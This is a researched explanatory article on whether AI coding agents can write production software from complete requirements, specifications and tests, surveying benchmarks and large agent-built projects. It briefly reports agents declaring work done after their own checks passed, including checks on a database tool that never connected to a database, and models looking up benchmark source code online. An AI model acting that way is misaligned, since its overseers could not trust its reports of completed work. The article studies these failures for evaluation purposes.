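# Can AI coding agents write production software on their own once requirements, specifications and tests are complete?

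## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies sell such agents, and by 2026 some professional engineers had stopped writing code by hand. Many of them now think that writing code is close to a solved problem, and that the remaining hard part is deciding what software should do and stating it exactly.

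That view includes the testable claim that agents can write production software without a human team if people supply good requirements, an exact specification, a suite of tests and a review that tries hard to find faults. Production software here means software that real users depend on and that someone has to secure, operate and change over years.

### One cycle of an agent's work

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes coding agents as systems that loop between a model writing code and tools compiling, running or testing it. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, shows the model the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and limits what it can access. Willison (2026) also quotes Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, who defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Some practitioners consider the harness more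 important than the model. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a June retreat of senior engineers, records this opinion from several sessions, based mostly on individual organisations' reports about themselves.

For example, an agent might be asked to write a function, a small named piece of a program, that splits a restaurant bill. The agent reads the project's files and writes a first version, which divides the total by the number of people and drops any fraction of a cent. Then it runs the project's tests. One test splits $100.00 among three people and fails, because three shares of $33.33 make $99.99. The harness passes the failure message back to the model. The model changes the code so that the first person also pays any leftover cents, then reruns the tests and stops because they pass.

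Emil Stenström, in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, explains that an agent left alone needs some way to follow its own progress, and that a complete test suite provides one. An agent's decision to stop is less reliable. Theo Luan (2026), in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks*, a study from the agent vendor Factory, points out that an agent's own checks cover only what it thought to build, so they miss any feature it didn't think of.

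### The terms, on the same example

Product requirements describe what software must do for its users, without specifying how. For the bill splitter, the requirement is that friends who ate together should each see a fair share to pay.

A technical specification is more exact about behaviour, interfaces, formats, errors and limits. Here, it could define the inputs as a total T in whole cents and a number of people n, and the result as a list of n whole-cent amounts that add up to exactly T. No two amounts differ by more than one cent, larger amounts come first, and zero people produces an error. For an ordinary bill, this leaves one right answer. If T divided by n is q with remainder r, the first r people pay q + 1 cents and the others pay q. The shares then add up to nq + r, which is T.

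A test suite is a set of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and check the results. Suppose the suite has three tests, which split $100.00 among three people, $90.00 among three people, and any bill among zero people. The agent's repaired function passes the first two, and passes the third once a line is added for the error. But it still splits $2.00 among three people incorrectly, charging them 68, 66 and 66 cents instead of the 67, 67 and 66 that the specification requires.

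A hidden test, which the agent never sees while it works and which is used only to grade the result, could catch this. The test is hidden because, as Luan observes, a small sample of cases becomes the target once it is visible, and passing it then shows little more than that the code handles those cases.

The expected output, here "67, 67 and 66", has to come from somewhere, and testers call its source the test oracle. The oracle could be the formula above, a person working out the answer by hand, or the restaurant's old till, if the new function is supposed to agree with it. (An existing program whose behaviour the new one must reproduce is a reference program.) Some oracles are stronger than others. "The shares must add up to the total" is true and easy to check, but a function that charges everything to one diner satisfies it. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, where nobody has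 written any checks, the oracle is the person who judges whether the result matches the goal, and who, unlike a test, gets tired.

In adversarial review, a person or agent tries to find faults in the work rather than finish it. A reviewer of the bill splitter might test a refund by splitting minus 100 cents among three people. The formula still works in Python, where whole-number division rounds down. The same code in C, where division rounds toward zero, gives everyone minus 33 cents and loses a cent. The specification does not define whether a refund is a valid input, so the reviewer has found either a bug in the code or a gap in the specification, and somebody must decide which. The payments company Block gives this job to a "coach" agent, which starts every review with a fresh context and sends its findings to the "player" agent that writes the code.

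### Three versions of the claim

People who say that agents can do the job, once the documents and tests are complete, may mean any of three things:

1. Agents can pass the tests, including hidden ones.
2. Agents can deliver software fit for production.
3. Agents can match a human team on the same work, in quality, time and cost.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass their tests. Human teams often ship faulty software, so an agent could match one and still produce software that no hospital should run. It could also produce excellent software at ten times the price.

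Fortune (2026) reported in June that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, advises companies to compare an agent's cost with what an engineer would have cost for the same work. He also recommends a "shootout" in which one team has Claude Code, another does not, and the company measures speed, security and polish. Because both teams include engineers, the shootout would not measure how well agents work on their own.

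The claim covers only cases where the requirements, specifications and tests are complete, so some popular arguments don't address it. For example, an agent that fails on a vague instruction is not a counterexample. The claim could also be true but matter very little, if hardly anyone has requirements, specifications and tests that are good enough. Much of the public dispute is about whether that is the case.

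### Four levels of specification

Requirements, specifications and tests can be more or less complete, and experiments on coding agents differ widely in how much of this material they give the agent. Grouping the experiments into four levels of completeness makes their results comparable.

| Level | What the agent has | For the bill splitter | What the agent must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
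| 1 | Prose only | "Split the bill fairly among the friends" | Units, rounding, order of shares, errors |
| 2 | Prose and fixed interfaces | Also the function's name, a total in cents, a number of people, a list as the result | Who pays the leftover cents |
| 3 | These plus visible tests | Also the three tests | The right result for every other kind of bill |
| 4 | These plus a reference program to run | Also the restaurant's old till | Which inputs to try on the till |

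An interface is the agreed set of names and formats through which other programs use the software. The step from level 3 to level 4 is large, because an agent with a reference program can make any number of new tests by running that program on different inputs and recording the outputs. But the agent will also copy the reference program's mistakes.

Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, describes a case at level 4. JustHTML is Stenström's parser, a program that turns the text of a web page into a structure other programs can use. Willison gave OpenAI's Codex agent the Python original, a public test suite for such parsers and five short prompts, then left it running while he went out. After three more prompts and a little over four hours in total, the agent had written 9,000 lines of JavaScript that passed about 9,200 tests. It could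 read the original's source code as well as run it, which is more help than level 4 requires. Willison concluded that if a problem can be reduced to a robust test suite, an agent left to loop on it will very probably succeed in the end. This is the first version of the claim in nearly its purest form. He leaves the other two versions as open questions: what it would take to trust such code in production, and how much better an expert team's library would be after several months of work.

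The levels rank information by kind, not by amount, so nine thousand tests without a reference program may well specify more than three tests with a buggy old till as the reference. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* instead orders specifications by strictness, from prose through example-based tests to "property-based" tests, which try thousands of random inputs against a general rule, and then to types and formal mathematics. The problem it describes with loose specifications also applies to the levels here, because the model has to guess what the developer wanted wherever the description leaves something out.

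### Who holds what

The best-known statement comes from Cherny, who called coding "largely solved—at least for the kind of programming that I do" on Lenny's Podcast in February 2026, according to a transcript on the site Versolexis. The episode's opening clips leave out the qualification, and the official page, Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, describes the episode as explaining why Cherny believes coding is "solved".

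In May the journalist Casey Newton put the engineers' objection to Cherny, that coding takes judgment and taste and agents can be bad at both. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny called the critique "totally right" and said that people had taken the remark out of context. Cherny's own codebases are new and fairly simple, but large customers such as NASA have big, complicated ones, and he said that "for them it's not solved yet".

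The scope of the statement has changed over the year, though. In February, Cherny expected coding to become increasingly solved for every kind of codebase "over the next few months", but the May interview did not support that expectation. In an August talk, he described coding as close to solved for most development tasks, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's write-up, *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026). The write-up also advises stating the goal, the constraints and the standard of completion, and giving the model tests or screenshots to check its work, which is close to the conditional claim.

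None of this describes agents working alone. In the February conversation, Cherny said that Claude reviews every proposed change at Anthropic and then a person does. Munis (2026) quotes the reason in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, which is that engineers cannot yet be "totally hands-off" with a program that many people run. Cherny sells the product, which is a reason to give these concessions more weight than the slogan.

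Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and attached no condition about specifications. At Davos in January, he predicted that AI might be six to twelve months away from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026).

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a more careful conditional claim ("SWE" is software engineering). It covers tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check. The author tentatively estimated that, as of March 2026, the best public models, well set up, succeed half the time at such tasks when they would take a person between a month and several years. For 90 percent reliability, the tasks would have to be much shorter. The essay attributes this success to the cycle described above, in which an agent builds a test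 suite and keeps improving its work against it. The agent can then recover from its bad decisions, so mistakes delay the project but seldom make it fail. The author's two large trials each produced what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after an hour or two of written guidance. The code was of low quality, and poor taste seemed to be a major cause even where the specification was very good. The essay therefore supports the first version of the claim and gives some reason to doubt the second.

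Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, wrote in October that agentic software engineering "remains far from solved". Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which announces a benchmark built around the remaining problems, says models still struggle to infer what the user intends, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. But it also says models have become very good at following long, careful specifications. Its example is a task from another benchmark, which is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists what to leave out, uses the old library as the standard of correctness, and requires a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. Cognition treats success on such a task as the easy part. Cognition and Cherny are therefore closer on whether agents can write software from complete requirements,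 specifications and tests than Cognition's "far from solved" and Cherny's "largely solved" suggest. They differ mainly over how much real work meets those conditions.

Waldek Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, makes a similar argument from inside large organisations. Mastykarz accepts that turning a well-specified problem into running code is increasingly solved, but says a request to "add a button" first raises the questions of which team owns the feature, what security rules apply and why nobody built it before. Consistent with this, participants at the Thoughtworks retreat reported that their developers produced far more, but the total time from idea to release had not improved because teams were now waiting for decisions and clear specifications.

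In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), Alex Ewerlöf rejects the claim more directly, arguing that most of the cost of software lies in maintenance, reliability, security and scale, and that agents do not dependably get even the required behaviour right. Ewerlöf accepts unread code only in a few kinds of program, such as personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts. For other software, the essay argues, a person must answer for failures, and nobody can answer for code they do not understand. This last argument would hold even if agents wrote flawless code, so better test results cannot settle it. The rest of the essay rests largely on experience rather than measurement. Working engineers who spoke to the trade publication LeadDev for *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026) were split. Drew DeVault said that a machine left to turn a design into code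 would ruin it, while Katie Wokasch expected engineers to write less syntax and exercise more judgment over what ships.

A third group objects to the claim's condition that specifications be complete, arguing that a specification complete enough to generate the program is already a program. The blog Haskell for all therefore calls it a misconception that specification documents are simpler than the code.

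### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether software meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification is what people need. On safety-critical projects, people independent of the builders often do both. Luan cites this practice as a precedent for separating the agent that builds from the agent that measures.

The claim is about verification, or whether agents can write software that meets a given specification. It doesn't address validation, or whether the specification describes what users want. Suppose one of the three friends had only a salad, and the friends wanted each person to pay for what they ordered. A bill splitter that meets the specification still charges all three the same, to the cent, and passes every visible and hidden test. More tests against the specification can't reveal the problem,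 because the specification itself is wrong.

Whether software is fit for production depends on both kinds of checking. If the specification omits a security rule that users need, an agent can meet the specification in full and still deliver software that nobody should deploy. Much of the work that Cherny expects engineers to keep doing, such as talking to users and figuring out what to build next, is validation or preparation for it. Several of the questions that Mastykarz asks about the button also fall into these categories.

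## Can agents build a whole program when its behaviour is fully specified?

The most direct test of the first version of the claim, that agents can pass tests they have never seen, is to give an agent an empty folder and a full description of a program, then grade what it builds. In 2026 the best agents often built small and medium-sized programs successfully, but rarely the largest ones. Their scores also depended heavily on what they could check their work against. One model solved more than half the tasks on one benchmark and none on another.

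A complete specification for a large program takes a long time to write, so most builders of these benchmarks start from an existing open-source program and derive the description and tests from it. The original program is proof that some program can pass the tests. On the four-level scale above, NL2Repo-Bench and *Zero2Repo* by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) are at level 2, with prose and fixed interfaces. *SWE-AGI* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) is at level 3 because agents also get some of the tests. *ProgramBench* by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) at Meta and *MirrorCode* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are at level 4 because both include a reference program to run, although ProgramBench misses part of level 3 because its agents get no tests.

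NL2Repo-Bench scores agents by the average share of hidden tests their programs pass. On the other four benchmarks, an agent solves a task only if its program passes every test.

| Benchmark | What the agent has | Hidden tests | Budget per attempt | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Repo | Requirements and an interface contract | All | 2 hours | 15 of 17 tasks |
| SWE-AGI | Published standards, a fixed interface, a tenth of the tests | Nine-tenths | No fixed limit | 19 of 22 tasks |
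| ProgramBench | Documentation and a runnable original | All | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 0 of 200 tasks |
| MirrorCode | Documentation, a runnable original, about two-thirds of the tests | About a third | 1 billion tokens (word fragments) for most programs | 56 percent |

### Written requirements and no tests

Each of Zero2Repo's 17 tasks is a real open-source project, such as a parser, a security library or a command-line tool, given a neutral name. Language models read the project's code and drafted requirements, which cover normal use, boundary cases and failures, and an interface contract, which fixes the names and formats that the tests rely on. One task is a parser for TOML, a configuration file format. Callers must be able to supply their own function for converting decimal numbers, and whole numbers must bypass it. The contract fixes the name of that option. A hidden test supplies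 a converter that keeps decimals exact and checks that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1, a value that ordinary binary arithmetic cannot store.

The agent decides everything else, including the program's structure and algorithms. It cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the original package. Before releasing a task, Yang and colleagues checked that an adapted copy of the original passed every hidden test and that versions with planted faults failed.

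They tried 18 pairings of model and harness, with one run per task. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness solved 15 of the 17 tasks, for about $81 and a little over four hours of work in total. Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness came next with 14, for $196. Astra failed 2 of 507 tests on one of its unsolved tasks and 12 of 320 on the other, a navigation filter. The navigation filter was the only task that no pairing solved, though the closest attempt passed 316 tests.

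Lower-ranked models also had many near misses, but many of their runs failed in other ways. Of the 172 unsuccessful runs, 121 ended with a program that was run on all the hidden tests, and 95 of those programs passed at least 90 percent of them. In most of the other 51 runs, the agent ran out of time or quit without submitting anything. The two-hour limit is short for writing a whole program, so the scores of slower models partly reflect their speed.

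The harness mattered as well. Astra solved three fewer tasks in OpenCode than in Codex, and Opus 5.5 solved three fewer in Anthropic's own Claude Code than in OpenCode. Some of this is luck, though. In OpenCode, Astra solved the 507-test task that it had missed in Codex, but missed four that it had solved in Codex. With a single run per task, the effect of the harness can't be separated from luck, and the score of 15 out of 17 could easily have been 13 or 16.

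On NL2Repo-Bench, agents work from specifications that annotators wrote for 104 Python libraries, with function signatures and usage examples. When the benchmark appeared, the strongest agents passed fewer than 40 percent of the hidden tests on average. In November, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reported a score of 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 of the tasks, at about $3 and 27 minutes per library. That is a large improvement, although the two figures cover different sets of tasks. The newer score is still well below the best agents' scores on Zero2Repo. Newer models explain some of that gap. The specifications may also explain some of it, since the Zero2Repo team checked and repaired each one for up to four rounds, until they found no more defects.

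### Why near misses count as failures

Suppose a program faces 700 tests, close to ProgramBench's median of 770, and passes each one independently with probability p. It passes all of them with probability p multiplied by itself 700 times:

- If p is 99 percent, the chance of passing everything is below 0.1 percent.
- If p is 99.9 percent, it is about 50 percent.
- If p is 99.99 percent, it is about 93 percent.

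Cutting the failure rate from one test in a thousand to one in ten thousand hardly changes the average share of tests passed, but it nearly doubles the share of tasks solved. The chance of passing every test falls as the test suite gets longer. One of MirrorCode's programs has 2,001 tests, and if each test has a 99.9 percent chance of passing, the chance of passing them all is about 14 percent.

Real tests are not independent. One missing rule in a parser tends to break several tests at once, so a program with a given average pass rate passes the whole suite more often than this arithmetic predicts. The arithmetic still shows why solve rates on these benchmarks can stay near zero for some time and then climb quickly with only modest changes in the agents.

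Yang and colleagues at Meta defend the strict rule by arguing that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track how much of the program works. If a bill-splitting program fails one test in 700, you can't tell from the score alone whether the fault is a misspelt error message or a leftover cent lost from every bill. The strict rule also suits the question of whether agents can work on their own, because nobody would be there to fix the last two failures in a program that passes 505 of 507 tests. A company with even one engineer to spare would judge that program quite differently.

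### A published standard and some of the tests

SWE-AGI is closer to a familiar engineering job, implementing a public standard. Its 22 tasks include parsers for web pages and data files, decoders for binary formats, the parts of a programming language's toolchain that read source code, and a solver for logic puzzles. An agent gets the official standard, a task description, the declarations of the functions it must write and 10 percent of the tests. It can submit any number of times, and after each submission it learns whether the program passed the hidden tests.

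That last detail makes SWE-AGI easier than it looks. The agent never sees the hidden tests, but it learns when its program isn't finished. Without that feedback, agents often misjudge whether they are done.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, including all 14 easy and medium ones and five of the eight hard ones. It passed 86 percent of the tests for the HTML parser, 17 percent for the JavaScript task, and all but 17 of 4,312 for the logic solver. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 15 tasks, but these included the HTML parser and the logic solver. No model solved the JavaScript task. GPT-5.2-Codex spent 42 hours on it, wrote more than 33,000 lines of code and still failed 14 of 618 tests.

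Zhang and colleagues estimate that each task would take an experienced developer weeks or months. Their results come from early 2026, and several generations of models have followed, so 19 of 22 is probably a minimum for current agents. Only the strongest models did this well. Six others, most of them cheaper or open-weight, solved at most two of the six easy tasks.

### A working original to copy

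In a MirrorCode task, the agent must write a program that prints exactly what an existing program prints. It can run the original on any input, but cannot read its code or use the internet. It also has the documentation and a tool that scores its work on the visible tests. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. When the first results came out in April, Rein (2026) noted in *MirrorCode* that METR had funded the benchmark and helped to develop it.

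The best-known case is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The best version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a niche command for editing dates. Gotree is therefore unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI calls the rebuilt program near-perfect.

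At launch, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56 percent, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90 percent of the tests.

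Epoch AI has since made the leaderboard harder, so launch scores can't be compared with current ones. It dropped the small programs and has agents write each of the remaining 15 twice, usually once in Go and once in Ada, a less common language. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved. In September, a Hacker News commenter pointed out that GPT-6 Astra ranked below the older Claude Fable 5.

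ProgramBench is much larger. Its 200 programs range from small utilities to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The agent gets documentation, some example files and the original program, which it can run but whose source code it can't read. It has no internet access, because several models with access looked up the source code. A separate agent that could read the source code wrote the hidden tests.

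When Meta released ProgramBench in May, nine models attempted every program and solved none. The best, again Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks. About a week later, on 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two settings, once in C and once in Python. Snorkel AI reported that the program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters.

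Scores have stayed low since then. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a model-testing company, listed a 7 percent score that appears to be for ProgramBench and ranked third among 66 models. The stated margin of 1.81 points matches 14 solved tasks out of 200. The score may not reflect Fable 5.1 alone, because Vals AI let two other Claude models take over whenever it refused a task. The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that another model took over from the earlier Fable 5 on every ProgramBench task.

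Results look much better when measured by the average share of tests passed. Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, passed an average of about 80 percent of the hidden tests on 30 ProgramBench tasks, ten drawn at random from each difficulty level.

### Why one model scored 56 percent and zero

Opus 4.7 led both benchmarks at launch, scoring 0 percent on ProgramBench and 56 percent on the other. Program size explains less of this gap than one might expect. ProgramBench includes some very large programs, the largest with 2.7 million lines of code, but its median program has about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree.

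Effort explains more. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged 93 model calls and $3.81 per task, while GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33. These agents usually marked the task as done and stopped before reaching the limit of 1,000 steps. The gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench task.

The ProgramBench agents probably stopped so early because they had no sign that their programs were wrong. A MirrorCode agent can run two-thirds of the tests at any time, and it goes back to work when one fails. The visible tests also show what sort of inputs the hidden ones will use. A ProgramBench agent must think of its own inputs, run the original program and its own on them, and compare the results. Lyu and colleagues read all 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on seven hard ProgramBench tasks, and found that the agent always stopped right after one of its own checks passed.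 On a database tool called skeema, those checks had never connected to a database.

Some critics think many of the tasks are unfair. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the hidden tests can cover obscure behaviour that nothing given to the agent would lead it to find. With the bill splitter, for example, suppose the restaurant's old till adds a service charge for parties of eight or more and its manual doesn't mention this. An agent can discover the charge by trying a party of eight, but it has no particular reason to. A tester who has read the till's code knows about the charge and writes a test for it.

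Yang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. They also argue that the agent can discover every behaviour the tests cover, because it can run any command that a test runs. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The service charge has no option of its own and depends only on the input, so checking the options would not reveal it. And even if an agent could discover a behaviour in principle, it may be unlikely to find it in six hours.

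FFmpeg is the clearest example. A Hacker News commenter who had downloaded the agent's materials wrote that the FFmpeg documentation was little more than a pointer to the real documentation online, which the agent couldn't access. Audio and video formats have specifications hundreds of pages long, and the commenter thought that working them out by experiment would take years.

In the same thread, one of MirrorCode's developers suspected that ProgramBench's creators had failed to get the best out of the models, set unfair tasks, or both. The developer has a rival benchmark to promote, but the MirrorCode team had also vetted its own programs by hand, which would be a lot of work for 200 programs. Another commenter replied that ProgramBench was simply harder because it used professional-grade C programs, while MirrorCode used routine ones. The developer answered that agents had failed even ProgramBench's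 easiest programs, while Opus 4.6 could rebuild almost everything in MirrorCode up to the size of gotree.

*ProgramBench Vetted* gives the critics some support. Vetto, a company that builds tasks of this kind, audited the public version and then made 50 new tasks with more checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments, ways to cheat and unfair requirements.

Unfair tests probably limit the score any agent could get on ProgramBench, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap at launch, because an agent that gives up on a program after 16 calls is far below that limit. The most informative experiment would be to run ProgramBench with two-thirds of its tests visible and with MirrorCode's budget.

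### Whether more agents help

If agents working alone stop too soon, a team might do better. Coding products such as Codex let a main agent hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel. Lyu and colleagues compared single agents with such teams on 30 random tasks from NL2Repo-Bench and 30 from ProgramBench.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents raised the average share of tests passed on NL2Repo-Bench from 67.7 to 70.6 percent, but the cost per task rose from about $3 to $12. On ProgramBench, the share rose from 76.2 to 77.4 percent and the cost from about $6 to $18. A single agent did as well or better for the same money. The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average.

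The teams did, however, make faster early progress on NL2Repo-Bench. Five minutes into a task, they were passing 47 percent of the tests and the single agents 17 percent. Those tests check each part of a library separately, so parts that subagents write in parallel begin to pass early. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent has joined the parts.

On 16 of ProgramBench's hardest tasks, subagents helped GPT-5.6 Sol more, by 8.8 points on average. The researchers suspected that teams did better because they checked more, so they instructed a single agent to try out the original program's whole public interface before writing anything and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This instruction alone added 6.7 points, at a small fraction of the extra cost of using subagents. A few tasks account for most of this gain, as the median was only 1.3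 points. On a database tool called atlas, the instruction raised the share of tests passed from 47 percent to 75 percent, close to a team's 77 percent.

Newer models needed less of this help. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol ran for 67 minutes on an average hard task and passed 74 percent of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 32 minutes and passed 56 percent. The extra instruction did not improve GPT-6.1 Sol's results, and subagents added only 2.8 points. This fits the idea that the older agents scored lower because they stopped too early. It also suggests that visible tests will help less as agents get better at checking their own work, though GPT-6.1 Sol still failed about a quarter of the tests on hard programs.

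In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to keep working on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours. As their conversations grew longer, single agents kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement. Agents restarted on the same code with an empty conversation progressed faster at first, but usually ended up close to the uninterrupted ones. Teams of agents finished clearly ahead of single agents on one task, a program that displays the differences between files, even at equal cost, but finished behind them on another, a compiler.

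### Whether the models remember the code

Most of these programs are open source, so the originals were probably in the models' training data. An agent that rebuilds gotree might partly be reproducing memorized code. A company's new payroll system isn't in any model's training data, so agents may do less well at building one.

Press (2026), a co-author of ProgramBench, replied that scores on such benchmarks start near zero, which would be odd if the models had memorised the answers. The low scores do show that memory alone isn't enough. But under all-or-nothing scoring, a program that passes 99 percent of its tests still gets a zero, so models could solve few tasks even if they remembered much of the code.

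Vetto makes a different argument, that a model that has seen a program's code may not be able to retrieve it from the program's behaviour alone. Researchers have found that a model that has learned a fact stated in one direction often can't produce it in reverse, which Vetto presents only as an analogy.

Epoch AI has more direct evidence from screening the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memory didn't dominate the results, but says it can't rule out that memory helped. It also keeps three of the 25 programs private so that developers can't train models on them.

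Another approach is to make recitation harder. Meta's team had models rebuild ProgramBench's programs in a different language from the original. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models, rose for all three GPT models and stayed about the same for the others, which isn't what one would expect if they had all been reciting. SWE-AGI's agents had to write in MoonBit, a language so new that there was little public code to copy. They may well have remembered how, for example, web page parsers work in other languages, but a human expert would use the same kind of knowledge.

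By contrast, Zero2Repo deliberately uses famous projects for its first 11 tasks, and Yang and colleagues expect higher scores on these than on unseen code. Going by the task numbers, Astra in Codex solved ten of the first 11 tasks and five of the other six. The two rates are similar, but six tasks are far too few to detect a difference.

So memory probably raises these scores, but nobody has measured by how much. How much this weakens the claim depends on the software. One commenter on Hacker News argued that recalling known patterns is a legitimate skill in a coding agent, and much commercial software resembles existing software. The results are weaker evidence about programs whose rules are new. Later versions of Zero2Repo are meant to use recently published projects and, where possible, private ones.

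## What happened when agents built real systems from specifications and tests?

Work on a benchmark ends once the hidden tests have run, but people go on to use the program a real project produces, and they find faults that no test covered. In 2026, three engineers described large real projects carried out by agents. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a compiler from scratch. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* each describe how agents moved an existing product to the programming language Rust.

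| Project | Agents started from | Finished code | Time | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude C compiler | An empty folder | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | About $165,000 |
| Copilot agent runtime | The TypeScript version | More than 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 |

The cost figures don't include people's time. Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, and Toub works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so all three have a reason to present agents favorably. Companies also rarely write at such length about failed projects. However, Carlini and Sumner list defects in detail, and outsiders have examined the code of both projects.

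### A C compiler from scratch

A compiler translates a program people can read into instructions a processor can run. In February, Carlini reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The short written brief specified an optimising compiler with no outside dependencies, compatible with the standard free compiler GCC and able to support several types of processor. It also specified a few points of internal design, and the agents decided the rest.

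Most of the specification was in the checks. Carlini collected high-quality public test suites for C compilers and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. The project therefore began at about level 3 on the four-level scale and reached level 4 when Carlini made GCC part of the tests. The agents had no internet access.

Each agent worked in the same cycle:

1. A script starts a session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep notes, choose what to do next and continue until the result is perfect.
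2. The agent claims a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system git forces the second to choose another.
3. The agent writes code and runs the tests.
4. It merges the other agents' latest changes, sends its own work to the shared copy and removes the text file.
5. The session ends, and the script starts a new one.

No agent directed the others, and they communicated only through the shared files. Most picked whatever problem looked most obvious. The script ran each agent in a loop with no exit, so the agents could not stop too early, as many did on ProgramBench. One agent did stop its loop by accidentally killing the process that ran it. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions.

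Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and feedback that showed the agents whether they were making progress. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because an agent would otherwise solve the wrong problem. They also had to suit a language model's limitations. Long printouts crowd out information the model needs, so the harness printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent always got the same random sample, so it could detect when it had broken something, and the agents' different samples together covered all the tests.

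Near the end of the project, agents often broke working features when they added new ones. In response, Carlini set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change, and added stricter rules to keep out changes that broke existing code.

The agents had trouble working in parallel when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. With a test suite of hundreds of separate tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But building the kernel is one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference to locate faults. A new test harness compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those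 files with GCC and tried again.

If one of 1,024 suspect files is faulty, giving half of the remaining suspects back to GCC each time isolates it in ten builds. This method let the agents work on different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

Carlini also gave some agents special jobs. One merged duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on making the compiled programs faster. Others wrote documentation or criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer would.

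The finished compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. It could also build large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and FFmpeg, and it passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. Carlini lists several limits:

- It couldn't build every project and was not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.
- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's.
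- With every optimisation on, it produced less efficient code than GCC with every optimisation off.
- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows 32 kilobytes for that code. The agents' version came to more than 60, so the compiler hands this stage to GCC.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing features. Continuous integration can reject such changes, but the agent still has to write one that works. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. He used to break into companies' products to test their security, and he was also uneasy that programmers might deploy software they had never checked themselves.

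### Two readings of the compiler

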